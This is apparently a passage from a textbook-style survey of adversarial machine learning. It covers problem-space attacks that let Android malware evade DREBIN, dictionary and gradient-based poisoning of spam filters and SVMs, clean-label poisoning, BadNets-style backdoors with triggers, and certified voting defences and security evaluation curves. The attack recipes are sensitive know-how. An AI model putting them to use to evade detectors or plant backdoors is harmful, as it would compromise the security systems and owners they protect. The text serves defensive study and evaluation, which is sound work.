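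The attacks even transferred to random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees and have no gradient. One tree separated 8s from 9s by testing whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more resistant on the Android data, where the attack changed at most 30 of 5,000 features, because few trees used any of the altered features. Keeping a model secret evidently offers limited protection when attackers can collect similar data.

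### From a feature vector back to a working program

Every attack above computes a list of feature values, and the attacker then needs a real email, file or program that has them. This is easy for images, because the features are the pixels, and nearly as easy for word-based filters and keyword counts, but it is often hard for software. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) defines the inverse feature-mapping problem as the risk that a change to the features corresponds to no feasible change to the object, so the altered program may not work. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) illustrates it with detectors that look for short sequences of code. An attacker can add a given sequence in many ways, some of which break the program or change what it does. Biggio and colleagues raised the problem in 2013 and suggested changing the real object at every step,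 keeping its features as close as possible to the path given by the gradient.

This is a serious objection to many published results. An experiment that edits feature vectors freely may count as successful evasions malware that nobody could build. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, answered it with a theory of attacks on real objects and a demonstration. An attack on a real object *z* has to specify four things:

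- the transformations available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it;
- the behaviour that *z* must keep, checked by tests;
- what makes the result plausible to a person who inspects it;
- the automatic clean-up that the changes must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these conditions usually alters features that the attacker did not intend to change. For example, code that calls a function also needs valid inputs and supporting files, which have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional features side-effect features, η. If *x* is the original feature vector and δ is the change that the attacker wanted, the modified program's feature vector is *x* + δ + η. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may help or hurt the attack.

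An attack on the real object can provably exist only if an attack on the feature vector exists under the corresponding limits. An attack on the feature vector also guarantees one on the real object if the attacker has transformations that can produce any permitted change in the features without side effects. A test on feature vectors can therefore rule out real attacks, provided the search is thorough and its limits include everything a real attacker could do. Finding an attack on the feature vector doesn't by itself prove that a working attack on the real object exists.

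Their demonstration was an attack on DREBIN, a linear SVM that judges Android apps by the presence of components such as permissions and web addresses. It works as follows:

1. From the weights, pick the 500 features that count most strongly towards a harmless label.
2. For each, find harmless apps that contain it and cut out the code responsible, along with everything that code needs to run.
3. Insert each piece of code into a nearly empty app to measure all its features, side effects included, and discard any piece that makes an app look more malicious overall.
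4. For a given malicious app, rank the remaining pieces by how far they would lower its score, and add them in that order until the classifier accepts the app.

The last step applies the greedy rule again, to whole pieces of code instead of single words. Pierazzi and colleagues kept the malware's behaviour intact by putting the new code behind conditions that are always false when the app runs, but that a program analysing the code can't easily recognise as false. They also limited new permissions, because too many would look suspicious.

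The experiments used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, with 5,952 malicious ones in the test set. DREBIN detected 5,330 of these. A hardened version, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features, detected 4,108. For both classifiers, the attack produced an accepted version of every detected app, except those on which the code-insertion tool crashed. This took a few minutes per app on average, and evading the hardened version required adding more features.

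Several conditions favoured the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge, and DREBIN examines an app's code without running it, so code that never executes could fool it. They checked that the altered apps still worked by installing and starting them on an emulator, which does not exercise every function. Even so, the result refutes the general claim that malware detectors can be evaded only in theory.

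How much side effects weaken an attack seems to depend on the features. *PAD* (2023) reports that side effects did not noticeably reduce the success of attacks in preliminary experiments with a refined version of DREBIN's features. It also describes earlier attacks that evaded PDF detectors even though they translated the desired changes into real files only approximately. Other attackers avoid this translation by altering the object itself and checking the detector's response. One method mutates files at random and keeps the variants that do best. The 2025 spam filter experiments mentioned earlier also altered the text itself, where inserting a word or choosing a synonym directly produces a message that can be sent.

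## Poisoning: corrupting the data a classifier learns from

To poison a classifier, an attacker only needs a way to add data to its training set. For example, anyone who can send an email can add data to the training set of a spam filter that retrains every week on its users' incoming mail.

### Turning ordinary words into signs of spam

The best-known early example is the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, in which an attacker gets messages full of ordinary words into the training mail as spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured its effect in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They let the attacker write the body of each message but not its headers, and assumed the filter always learns the attack messages as spam. The attacker doesn't have to corrupt any labels, because the messages really are spam.

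SpamBayes gives each word *w* a raw score

*P*(*w*) = *s*(*w*) / [*s*(*w*) + *h*(*w*)]

where *s*(*w*) is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word and *h*(*w*) the fraction of legitimate messages that do. It pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the most telling scores in a message into a total between 0 and 1. By default, a total above 0.9 means spam, a total of 0.15 or less means legitimate, and anything between is "unsure".

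Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "agenda" occurs in 5 of the spams and 50 of the legitimate messages. Its score is 0.001 / 0.011, or about 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing the word are added as spam, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spams, and its score rises to about 0.68. A word ten times as common in both spam and legitimate mail would also start at about 0.09 but rise only to about 0.23. The attack therefore raises the scores of rare words most.

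Adding one word to an attack message has almost no effect on the scores of other words, and a higher word score never lowers a message's total. The best attack message therefore contains every word that legitimate mail might use. Nelson and colleagues approximated this message with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and with the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

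The percentage of messages understates the size of the attack. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. A check on message length would catch this version, though Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt.

The focused attack needs fewer words, but the attacker must know something about the message to be blocked. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message and used 300 attack messages, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

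### Two nested optimisations

SpamBayes is easy to poison because it scores each word almost independently. In most classifiers, the effect of a new training example depends on all the other examples, so the attacker has to predict how the learner will respond. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the general problem in two levels:

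maximise *L*(*D*ᵥₐₗ, *ŵ*) over the permitted poisoning points *D*ₚ

where *ŵ* minimises ℒ(*D*ₜᵣ ∪ *D*ₚ, *w*)

The lower line is ordinary training, except that the training set *D*ₜᵣ now includes the attacker's points. In the upper line, the attacker evaluates the resulting parameters *ŵ* on clean validation data *D*ᵥₐₗ and chooses the points that maximise the loss. An attacker who wants a particular error, such as 8s classified as 3s, relabels the validation data accordingly and minimises the loss instead.

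The model's parameters stay fixed during an evasion attacker's search, but a poisoning attacker must train a new model to test each position of a poisoning point. Trying positions at random is therefore far too slow. The attacker needs to know which direction to move a point, which means working out how the trained model changes when the point moves.

### The gradient for a support vector machine

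*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) solved this for the SVM. Earlier studies of this kind dealt only with simple anomaly detectors, which a later section covers.

As before, the SVM's score is *g*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ*k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*. For each training example, let *m*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ*g*(*x*ᵢ) − 1, which is positive if the example lies on the correct side with room to spare. When training has reached its optimum, every example belongs to one of three groups:

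- if *m*ᵢ > 0, the weight αᵢ is 0 and the example has no influence;
- if *m*ᵢ = 0, the example lies exactly on the margin and αᵢ is between 0 and a cap *C*;
- if *m*ᵢ < 0, the example is too close to the boundary or on the wrong side, and αᵢ equals *C*.

The weights must also satisfy Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0.

Now move the attack point *x*ₚ by a tiny amount. As long as no example changes group, the weights at 0 and at *C* stay where they are. Only the margin examples' weights and the constant *b* can adjust, and they have to adjust so that *m*ᵢ remains exactly 0 for every margin example. This is why the solution changes smoothly, and it also determines the change. Write *Q*ᵢⱼ for *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) and a prime for the rate of change as one coordinate of *x*ₚ moves. Differentiating the conditions gives

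Σ *Q*ᵢⱼαⱼ′ + *y*ᵢ*b*′ = −αₚ*Q*ᵢₚ′ for every margin example *i*

Σ *y*ⱼαⱼ′ = 0

with both sums over the margin examples *j*. These are linear equations, with as many equations as unknowns, so solving them yields all the αⱼ′ and *b*′.

The effect on a validation example *k* follows:

*m*ₖ′ = Σ *Q*ₖⱼαⱼ′ + *y*ₖ*b*′ + αₚ*Q*ₖₚ′

The last term is the direct pull of the attack point, and the others come from the readjustment of the rest of the classifier. The validation loss is the sum of −*m*ₖ over the examples for which *m*ₖ is negative, so its gradient is the sum of −*m*ₖ′ over the same examples. The attack then runs as follows:

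1. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included, updating the previous solution instead of starting afresh.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss for every coordinate of the point.
4. Move the point a small, fixed distance along the gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss hardly rises any more.

The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the groups stay the same. The gradient is also proportional to the point's weight αₚ, so the attack stalls if the point moves so far into the class it is labeled as that αₚ falls to zero. The loss has many local peaks, so the attack finds a good position but not necessarily the best one.

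Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images and 500 validation images for each pair. In the runs they show, a single attack point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the unmodified, mislabelled copy from step 1, so the increase comes from moving the point. The final images are visibly blends of the two digits. The foot of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, and the 4 gains a rounded smudge like a 0.

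One point in about a hundred is a sizable share of the training data, and results varied a lot between training sets this small. The attacker also chose the label, which Biggio and colleagues call an important practical limitation. If trusted people assign the labels, the attacker would have to fool them too.

### Why deep networks needed other attacks

The same reasoning works in principle for any learner with a smooth training loss. At the optimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it must stay zero as the poisoning point moves. The gradient of the attacker's objective is then −*BH*⁻¹*v*, where *v* is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the parameters, *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of parameters, and *B* is the derivative of the training gradient with respect to the poisoning point. With *p* parameters, computing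 and inverting *H* takes time proportional to *p*³ and memory proportional to *p*². For a network with a million parameters, *H* has a trillion entries, whereas the SVM attack only had to solve a small system of equations for the margin examples.

Some shortcuts avoid storing *H*, but they still assume that training has reached an exact optimum. Training for deep networks usually stops well short of one, and it may be impractical to train them precisely enough to compute a reliable gradient.

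Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption. They trained the learner for a limited number of gradient steps and calculated how the poisoning point affected the parameters through those steps. Storing the parameters after every step would use too much memory, so their algorithm recovers them by running the steps backwards. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps, and they used between 60 and 200.

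This attack raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and a small neural network's to 25%, when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. In a task of recognizing the ten digits, poisoning points that made up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled a linear classifier's error. Points computed against one linear classifier worked about as well on another, but points computed against the neural network did much less harm to the linear classifiers. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported that classical poisoning methods did not work on deep networks.

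That conclusion applies to attacks on overall accuracy. Causing a single error is much easier, because a large network can fit one odd example without changing its other predictions.

### Correctly labelled poisons aimed at one image

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, removed the need to control labels. Their attacker wants the network to mistake one particular image, the target *t*, for a member of another class. The attacker takes an ordinary image *b* from that class and alters it slightly to produce the poison

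*p* = arg min ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

where *f*(*x*) is the list of features that the network computes in its next-to-last layer. The β term keeps the poison looking like *b*, so an honest labeller gives it *b*'s label. The other term brings its features close to the target's, which is why the method is known as feature collision. A network trained to give the poison its correct label will tend to give the nearby target the same one.

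This works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes a network that somebody else has trained, freezes it and trains only a new final layer. Shafahi and colleagues tried it on a network that told dogs from fish, with 1,800 training images and one poison. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test images and succeeded every time. Accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, so a routine accuracy test would not detect the attack. As they point out, the task was unusually favourable to the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 examples and could fit any of them exactly.

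When training adjusts every layer, the collision does not last, because the network changes its early layers until the poison's features are back among those of its own class. The target's features stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues countered this with about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, and reached success rates of up to 60%.

Later attacks relaxed other conditions. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target with several poisons in feature space, which made a network the attacker had never seen more likely to assign the target to the poisons' class. *MetaPoison* used a workable approximation to the two-level problem to poison networks trained from random initial weights.

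### Backdoors

A correctly labelled poison affects only the image the attacker made it for, whereas a backdoor affects every input that carries a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies and giving them the label they wanted the network to predict. The copies have only the trigger in common, so the network learns to associate it with the new label. Images without the trigger keep their true labels, and the network still classifies them correctly.

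Gu and colleagues' simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. They tested all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on no more than 0.09% of marked digits. Some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic sign detector, a yellow square the size of a sticky note made the network read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs. They also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

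Their attacker was a dishonest contractor who trains the whole network for the victim and can therefore adjust the training settings as well as the data. They also poisoned a large share of the data, although 10% of the digits was enough. Other researchers have since planted backdoors with much less. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) reports tests in which poisoning 1%, 2% and 5% of the data left accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. On synthetic data, with 1% of the data poisoned and the strongest trigger, the backdoor worked on 70% of marked inputs in a model that learned its own features and on 33% in a linear model.

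Simpler classifiers are also vulnerable. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in several kinds of classifier, including random forests and linear SVMs, worked on at least 96.7% of marked images of digits and clothing. Ordinary accuracy on the clothing images fell most, by 3.3 percentage points, when a fifth of the training data was poisoned.

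| Attack | Goal | Amount of training data | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Errors on as many inputs as possible | 1% of messages for SpamBayes; up to 15% in the tests by Muñoz-González and colleagues | Large, since this is the aim |
| Targeted | A chosen label for one chosen input | One image with a frozen network; about 50 when all layers train | Hardly any; 0.2 points in the dog and fish test |
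| Backdoor | A chosen label for any input with the trigger | Often 1% to 10% | Small; at most 0.17 points on digits in *BadNets* |

Targeted attacks and backdoors are usually integrity violations in the older terminology. The focused attack on SpamBayes, a targeted availability attack, is an exception.

Availability attacks on neural networks have received less attention, but new ones continue to appear. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes one in which adding 200 samples lowered a digit classifier's accuracy by 10% after five passes through the data. Choosing which clean examples came first in training changed accuracy by only one or two percentage points after the first pass.

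### Published attacks under a common test

By 2020, papers were reporting success rates near 90% for targeted attacks and backdoors with correct labels. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) examined four of these attacks and found that the experiments could not be compared, because they used different networks, training methods and limits on how far a poison could differ from a natural image. Feature collision had mostly been tested on images of frogs and airplanes, and its rival on ships and frogs. Some "transfer learning" experiments had trained the final layer on the same images used to train the frozen network. Some poisons that were meant to look natural were visibly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.

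Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt each original experiment and then changed one condition at a time. Using the most common training algorithm and adding randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, both standard practice, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of Zhu and colleagues' convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, a problem for an attacker who wants a camera to misread a physical object. The percentage of data poisoned, the usual measure of how much an attacker can change, also proved unreliable. With 1% poisoned each time, success varied with the size of the training set, in different ways for different attacks.

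Their common test used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Each pixel of a poison could change by at most 8 levels out of 255, and targets were picked at random. The attacker could poison 25 of 2,500 images when the victim's network was frozen, or 500 of 50,000 when the victim trained a network from scratch. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over 100 trials.

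| Attack | Rebuilt original test | Frozen network, known to attacker | Frozen network, unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26 |

The newer attacks in the last two rows did much better in some settings, so the test doesn't show that poisoning is harmless. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes this point and adds that stronger attacks may follow. The limit on pixel changes matters only if somebody looks at the images. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that evading automatic checks may often matter more to an attacker than making the images look natural.

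Later benchmarks address the attacks that this one left out or covered in little depth. Recent papers such as *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) and *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) cite BackdoorBench for backdoors and APBench for availability attacks.

Even when attacks are tested in the same way, an average success rate can hide large differences between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, took the method behind Witches' Brew from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark and used it to poison 1% of the training data. They targeted 100 airplane images, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, and ran each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.4% succeeded in fewer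 than 40% of trials.

Xu and colleagues' average is three times the 26% in the table, probably in part because they let the attacker know the victim's network design, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three designs, two of them unknown to the attacker. The two figures measure different things, which is a good reason to state what the attacker knew next to any success rate.

Xu and colleagues could predict, without running an attack, which images would be hard to poison. They trained clean networks from many random starting points and recorded how often the networks classified each image correctly during training. Poisoning succeeded 93.8% of the time on average for images that the networks often got wrong. For images that they consistently got right, the rate fell as low as 47.3% for some target classes. Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by the hardest targets,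 and suggest that defenders give the easiest ones extra protection.

Research on defences against backdoors has similar problems. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers in *SoK*. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a more challenging image collection. Researchers had tested few defences against correctly labelled poisons, and almost none against an attacker who knew about the defence. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which defences often did substantially worse on harder data and against less conspicuous triggers.

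### Filtering the data, and guarantees by vote

An obvious defence is to remove harmful examples before training. Nelson and colleagues tested each new message by training small filters with and without it and comparing their results on 50 other messages. They did this five times per message, with 20 training messages each time. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught all the attack messages without a false alarm.

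The method failed against the focused attack because that attack targets one future message, and its effect does not show up in the validation mail. Any filter that looks for a drop in accuracy has the same weakness, since targeted poisons and backdoors barely reduce accuracy.

A certified defence instead guarantees that a prediction will not change under any attack, known or unknown, up to a stated size. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by splitting the training set into *k* parts, training a separate model on each and returning the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example changes one part and at most one vote.

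Suppose there are 50 models, of which 31 classify an image as a ship, 12 as a frog and 7 as something else. Each poisoned part can at worst turn a vote for "ship" into a vote for "frog", which narrows the lead of 19 by two. After nine such changes the vote is 22 to 21 and the answer is still "ship". After ten it is 21 to 22. In general, a prediction *c* is safe against any

ρ = ⌊(*n*(*c*) − max [*n*(*c*′) + 1 if *c*′ wins ties]) / 2⌋

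insertions and deletions, where *n*(*c*) is the number of votes for *c*, the maximum runs over the other classes *c*′, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If "frog" wins ties, this gives (31 − 13)/2 = 9. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the certificate covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

The guarantee also means that if the defender's data already contain up to nine poisoned images, the models would have given the same answer without them. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it covers backdoors too, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The models must be exactly reproducible, so Levine and Feizi sorted the data and fixed the random seeds.

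Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy because each model sees only a fraction of it. On handwritten digits, 1,200 models with 50 images each were right 95.9% of the time as a group, and half of the test images had correct predictions that were certified safe against 448 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, 50 models with 1,000 images each reached only 70.2% accuracy, and half of the test images had correct predictions certified against nine changes. Using 250 models lowered the accuracy to 55.7% and the number of changes to five, because weaker models agree less. By comparison, the common test described above allowed 500 poisons on CIFAR-10. A certificate is a lower bound, however, so the prediction for an image without one may still be hard to change by poisoning.

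If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn features from all the training images and use only the labels from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models trained this way, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half the test images against 392 changed labels.

Researchers have since improved the voting scheme, for instance by letting each example train several models in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of *N* examples can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If that is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models make the best use of their data. Large gains would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

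Other certificates apply to a single model and bound how much poisoning can change its parameters during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes bounds that never overstate a model's safety but may fail to certify some safe predictions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids these omissions for standard training by encoding the whole process as an optimisation problem that can be solved exactly.

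Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) that finding the smallest number of label changes that flips one prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. They compute upper and lower bounds on that number instead.

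## The security evaluation procedure for classifiers

Certificates exist for only some learners and some attacks. For most classifiers, a designer has to attack the classifier and measure the damage to find out how well it would withstand an attacker. Researchers had done this for years, but they built each test for one application, one classifier and one attack, which made the results hard to compare or reuse. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues proposed a general procedure that works for both evasion and poisoning.

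### What cross-validation leaves out

Cross-validation draws a spam filter's training and test data from the same collection. All the spam in that collection dates from before the filter existed, so none of the spammers who wrote it were trying to beat that filter. Cross-validation therefore estimates performance without an attack, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. Two filters that both catch 98% of the spam get the same result, even if a spammer can defeat one by changing five words but must change forty to defeat the other.

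Tests designed for concept drift don't help much either. They measure how quickly a classifier recovers after its data have changed, whereas a security test should find weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

### Reactive and proactive arms races

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes a spammer who finds that a filter counts "cheap" against a message and writes "che4p" instead. The designer collects the new spam and retrains the filter, which then treats "che4p" as a sign of spam too, so the spammer needs another spelling. This is a reactive arms race, in which each side responds to what the other has already done. Each time the spammer changes tactics, spam gets through until the designer updates the filter.

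In a proactive arms race, the designer works out before deployment what an attacker would probably try, simulates the attack, measures the damage, adds a countermeasure if the damage is serious, and then attacks the improved design. For the spam filter, it would be enough to assume that spammers can disguise any word they like and to test what happens when they do, without guessing the spelling "che4p".

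### The four steps

The designer first defines an attack scenario in terms of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, following the attack model described earlier. In the 2014 version, the designer also specifies whether the attacker gets feedback from the classifier and whether the attack changes the proportions of the two classes, for instance by flooding a filter with extra spam. The strategy must be specific enough to simulate, so it includes the new class proportions, the fraction of each class that the attacker alters, and how the attacker alters the features.

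In the second step, the designer turns these statements into a model of the data. Let *Y* be the class of a sample, legitimate (L) or malicious (M), and let *X* be its features. The variable *A* is T if the attacker has manipulated the sample and F if not. Each class is then a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples:

*p*(*X*|*Y*) = *p*(*X*|*Y*, *A*=T) *p*(*A*=T|*Y*) + *p*(*X*|*Y*, *A*=F) *p*(*A*=F|*Y*)

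Here *p*(*A*=T|*Y*) is the fraction of samples in class *Y* that the attacker has manipulated. The untouched samples follow the distribution of the designer's collected data, *p*(*X*|*Y*, *A*=F) = *p*ᴰ(*X*|*Y*). The class proportions *p*(*Y*) complete the model.

Suppose half of all mail is spam and spammers disguise 80% of the spam. A test set of 10,000 messages would then contain about 5,000 legitimate messages, 1,000 ordinary spam messages and 4,000 disguised ones. The designer specifies one such model of the data for the training set, which a poisoning attack changes, and another for the test set, which an evasion attack changes.

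The designer rarely has a formula for the distribution of manipulated samples, so they run the attack on real samples and use the resulting collection in place of the distribution. They can generate the attacks with any method, including the specialised ones from earlier studies.

The third step is to construct the training and test sets. The designer first splits the collected data in the usual way, for example by cross-validation, and then builds each set as follows:

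1. Draw a label, legitimate or malicious, according to *p*(*Y*).
2. Decide at random whether the attacker has manipulated the sample, using the probability for that label.
3. Draw the features from the matching distribution. If there is no formula, pick a sample at random from the matching collection, and leave it there so that it can come up again.
4. Add the features and the label to the set, and repeat until the set is large enough.

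Some poisoning attacks compute each new attack sample from the current training set, including the attack samples already added. For these attacks, the designer first draws each sample's label and whether it is manipulated, then fills in the unmanipulated samples, and finally adds the attack samples one at a time.

The last step is an ordinary performance test. The designer trains the classifier on the constructed training set, tests it on the constructed test set, and averages the results if there are several pairs of sets. Repeating the whole procedure with stronger attacks shows how fast performance falls.

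### Eight spam filters that looked the same

Biggio and colleagues first used the procedure to choose between spam filters. Their hypothetical designer could use a linear SVM or logistic regression, both of which produce linear classifiers, with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, which made eight possible models. The mail came from the TREC 2007 collection of 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spams. They trained each filter on 10,000 messages and tested it on 10,000 later ones, since a filter in use also has to classify mail newer than its training data.

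The simulated spammer used the greedy attack on linear filters to change up to a set number of words in each message. In the data model, the attacker manipulates all the spam in the test set and none of the legitimate mail, while the training set and class proportions stay the same.

The performance measure had to reflect that blocking legitimate mail is worse than letting spam through. At any threshold, a filter catches some fraction of the spam and blocks some fraction of the legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues plotted the first fraction against the second and measured the area under the part of the curve where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that catches no spam scores 0.

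Without an attack, all eight models performed about equally well, so a designer using the standard test could have picked any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates, and all reached zero once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the model. A score of zero means that the filter would catch no spam even if its owner accepted losing a tenth of the legitimate mail. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength, so the designer should choose that model, and loses no accuracy by doing so.

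This result was hard to predict, because a longer word list also gives the spammer more words to choose from. The model may have spread its weight over more words, so that each change had less effect. Biggio and Roli describe earlier defences that evened out the weights of linear filters for this reason. But the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse, so the length of the list can't fully explain the result.

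The ranking also applies only to this attack and this collection of mail. It might have been different if a spammer had poisoned the training data.

### Reading a security evaluation curve

A security evaluation curve plots performance against attack strength. For evasion, the horizontal axis might show the number of changed words or the size of the change to an image. For poisoning, it might show the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls.

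Suppose two spam filters block the same small fraction of legitimate mail, and a tester measures how much spam each catches as the spammer changes more words.

| Words changed per message | Spam caught by filter A | Spam caught by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% |
| 10 | 70% | 84% |
| 20 | 25% | 66% |
| 30 | 2% | 40% |

Filter A does better on the ordinary test, shown in the first row. If we join the points with straight lines, the curves cross at about six changed words, so filter A is the right choice if a sales pitch stops working after five changes, and filter B if it still works after ten. The designer can also start from a requirement, such as catching at least 80% of spam. Filter A fails to meet this requirement after about eight changed words, and filter B after about twelve.

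Neither filter is more secure in general, so a designer can make either one look better by reporting a single point on the curve. The 2014 paper's third experiment, on network intrusion detection, showed such a crossing in real data.

Biggio and Roli report a similar trade-off for a humanoid robot's vision system that classified 28 kinds of object, such as cups and detergents. One version rejected any image whose features lay too far from the training data. It made a few more mistakes on ordinary images but resisted small alterations better. This advantage disappeared under larger alterations, because the features of the altered images became indistinguishable from those of the wrong object.

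The attack at each point of the curve should be as strong as the limit on changes allows. Biggio and Roli therefore prefer attacks that seek the most confident error to those that seek the smallest change that causes an error. The average size of those smallest changes describes a typical sample, but a designer needs the curve to see how many samples would fail at a given attack strength. The designer can then state that performance should drop by no more than δ as long as the changes are no larger than ε, provided that the tester's attack was close to the best possible.

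### A face, a finger and a likelihood ratio

Biggio and colleagues also tested the face-and-fingerprint system described earlier. A common belief was that such systems improve security as well as accuracy, since an impostor would have to fake both traits. The test used a public NIST set of matching scores for 517 people. Each person has one genuine pair of scores, from a comparison with their own stored face and fingerprint, and 516 impostor pairs from comparisons with everyone else's. Biggio and colleagues used 80% of the resulting 517 genuine and 266,772 impostor samples for training and 20% for testing.

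The system accepts a person if

*p*(*x*fing, *x*face | genuine) / *p*(*x*fing, *x*face | impostor) ≥ *t*

where *x*fing and *x*face are the two matching scores and *t* is a threshold. It treats the scores as independent within each class, so the ratio is the product of one ratio for the finger and one for the face.

To simulate an attack on one trait, Biggio and colleagues replaced the impostor's score for that trait with the score of the genuine user under attack and left the other score unchanged. They tested fingerprints and faces separately. A designer might choose a threshold at which, without an attack, the system accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. At the same threshold, the system accepted 10% of impostors when they faked the face and about 70% when they faked the fingerprint.

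This can happen because the system multiplies the two ratios. Suppose it accepts anyone whose product exceeds 20. A copied fingerprint gets a score that is 5,000 times as likely for the genuine user as for an impostor, while the impostor's own face gets a score that is 50 times as likely for an impostor. The product is 5,000/50 = 100, so the system lets the impostor in. Every impostor in the training data had used their own finger, so high fingerprint scores were very rare among impostors and counted as overwhelming evidence of a genuine user.

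The designer learns that the second trait adds little protection against someone who can copy the first, and that the fingerprint is the weaker point. The designer could then add a sensor that checks whether the finger is alive, or combine the scores with a rule that accounts for fakes. Cross-validation would have shown only the 0.001 rate.

### How perfect are real fakes?

The 0.10 and 0.70 depend on the assumption of perfect fakes, which let Biggio and colleagues reuse the genuine scores instead of making fakes. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) also tested real fakes in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*. They confirmed that faking a single trait can mislead a combined system, but found that the assumption of perfect fakes can be too pessimistic.

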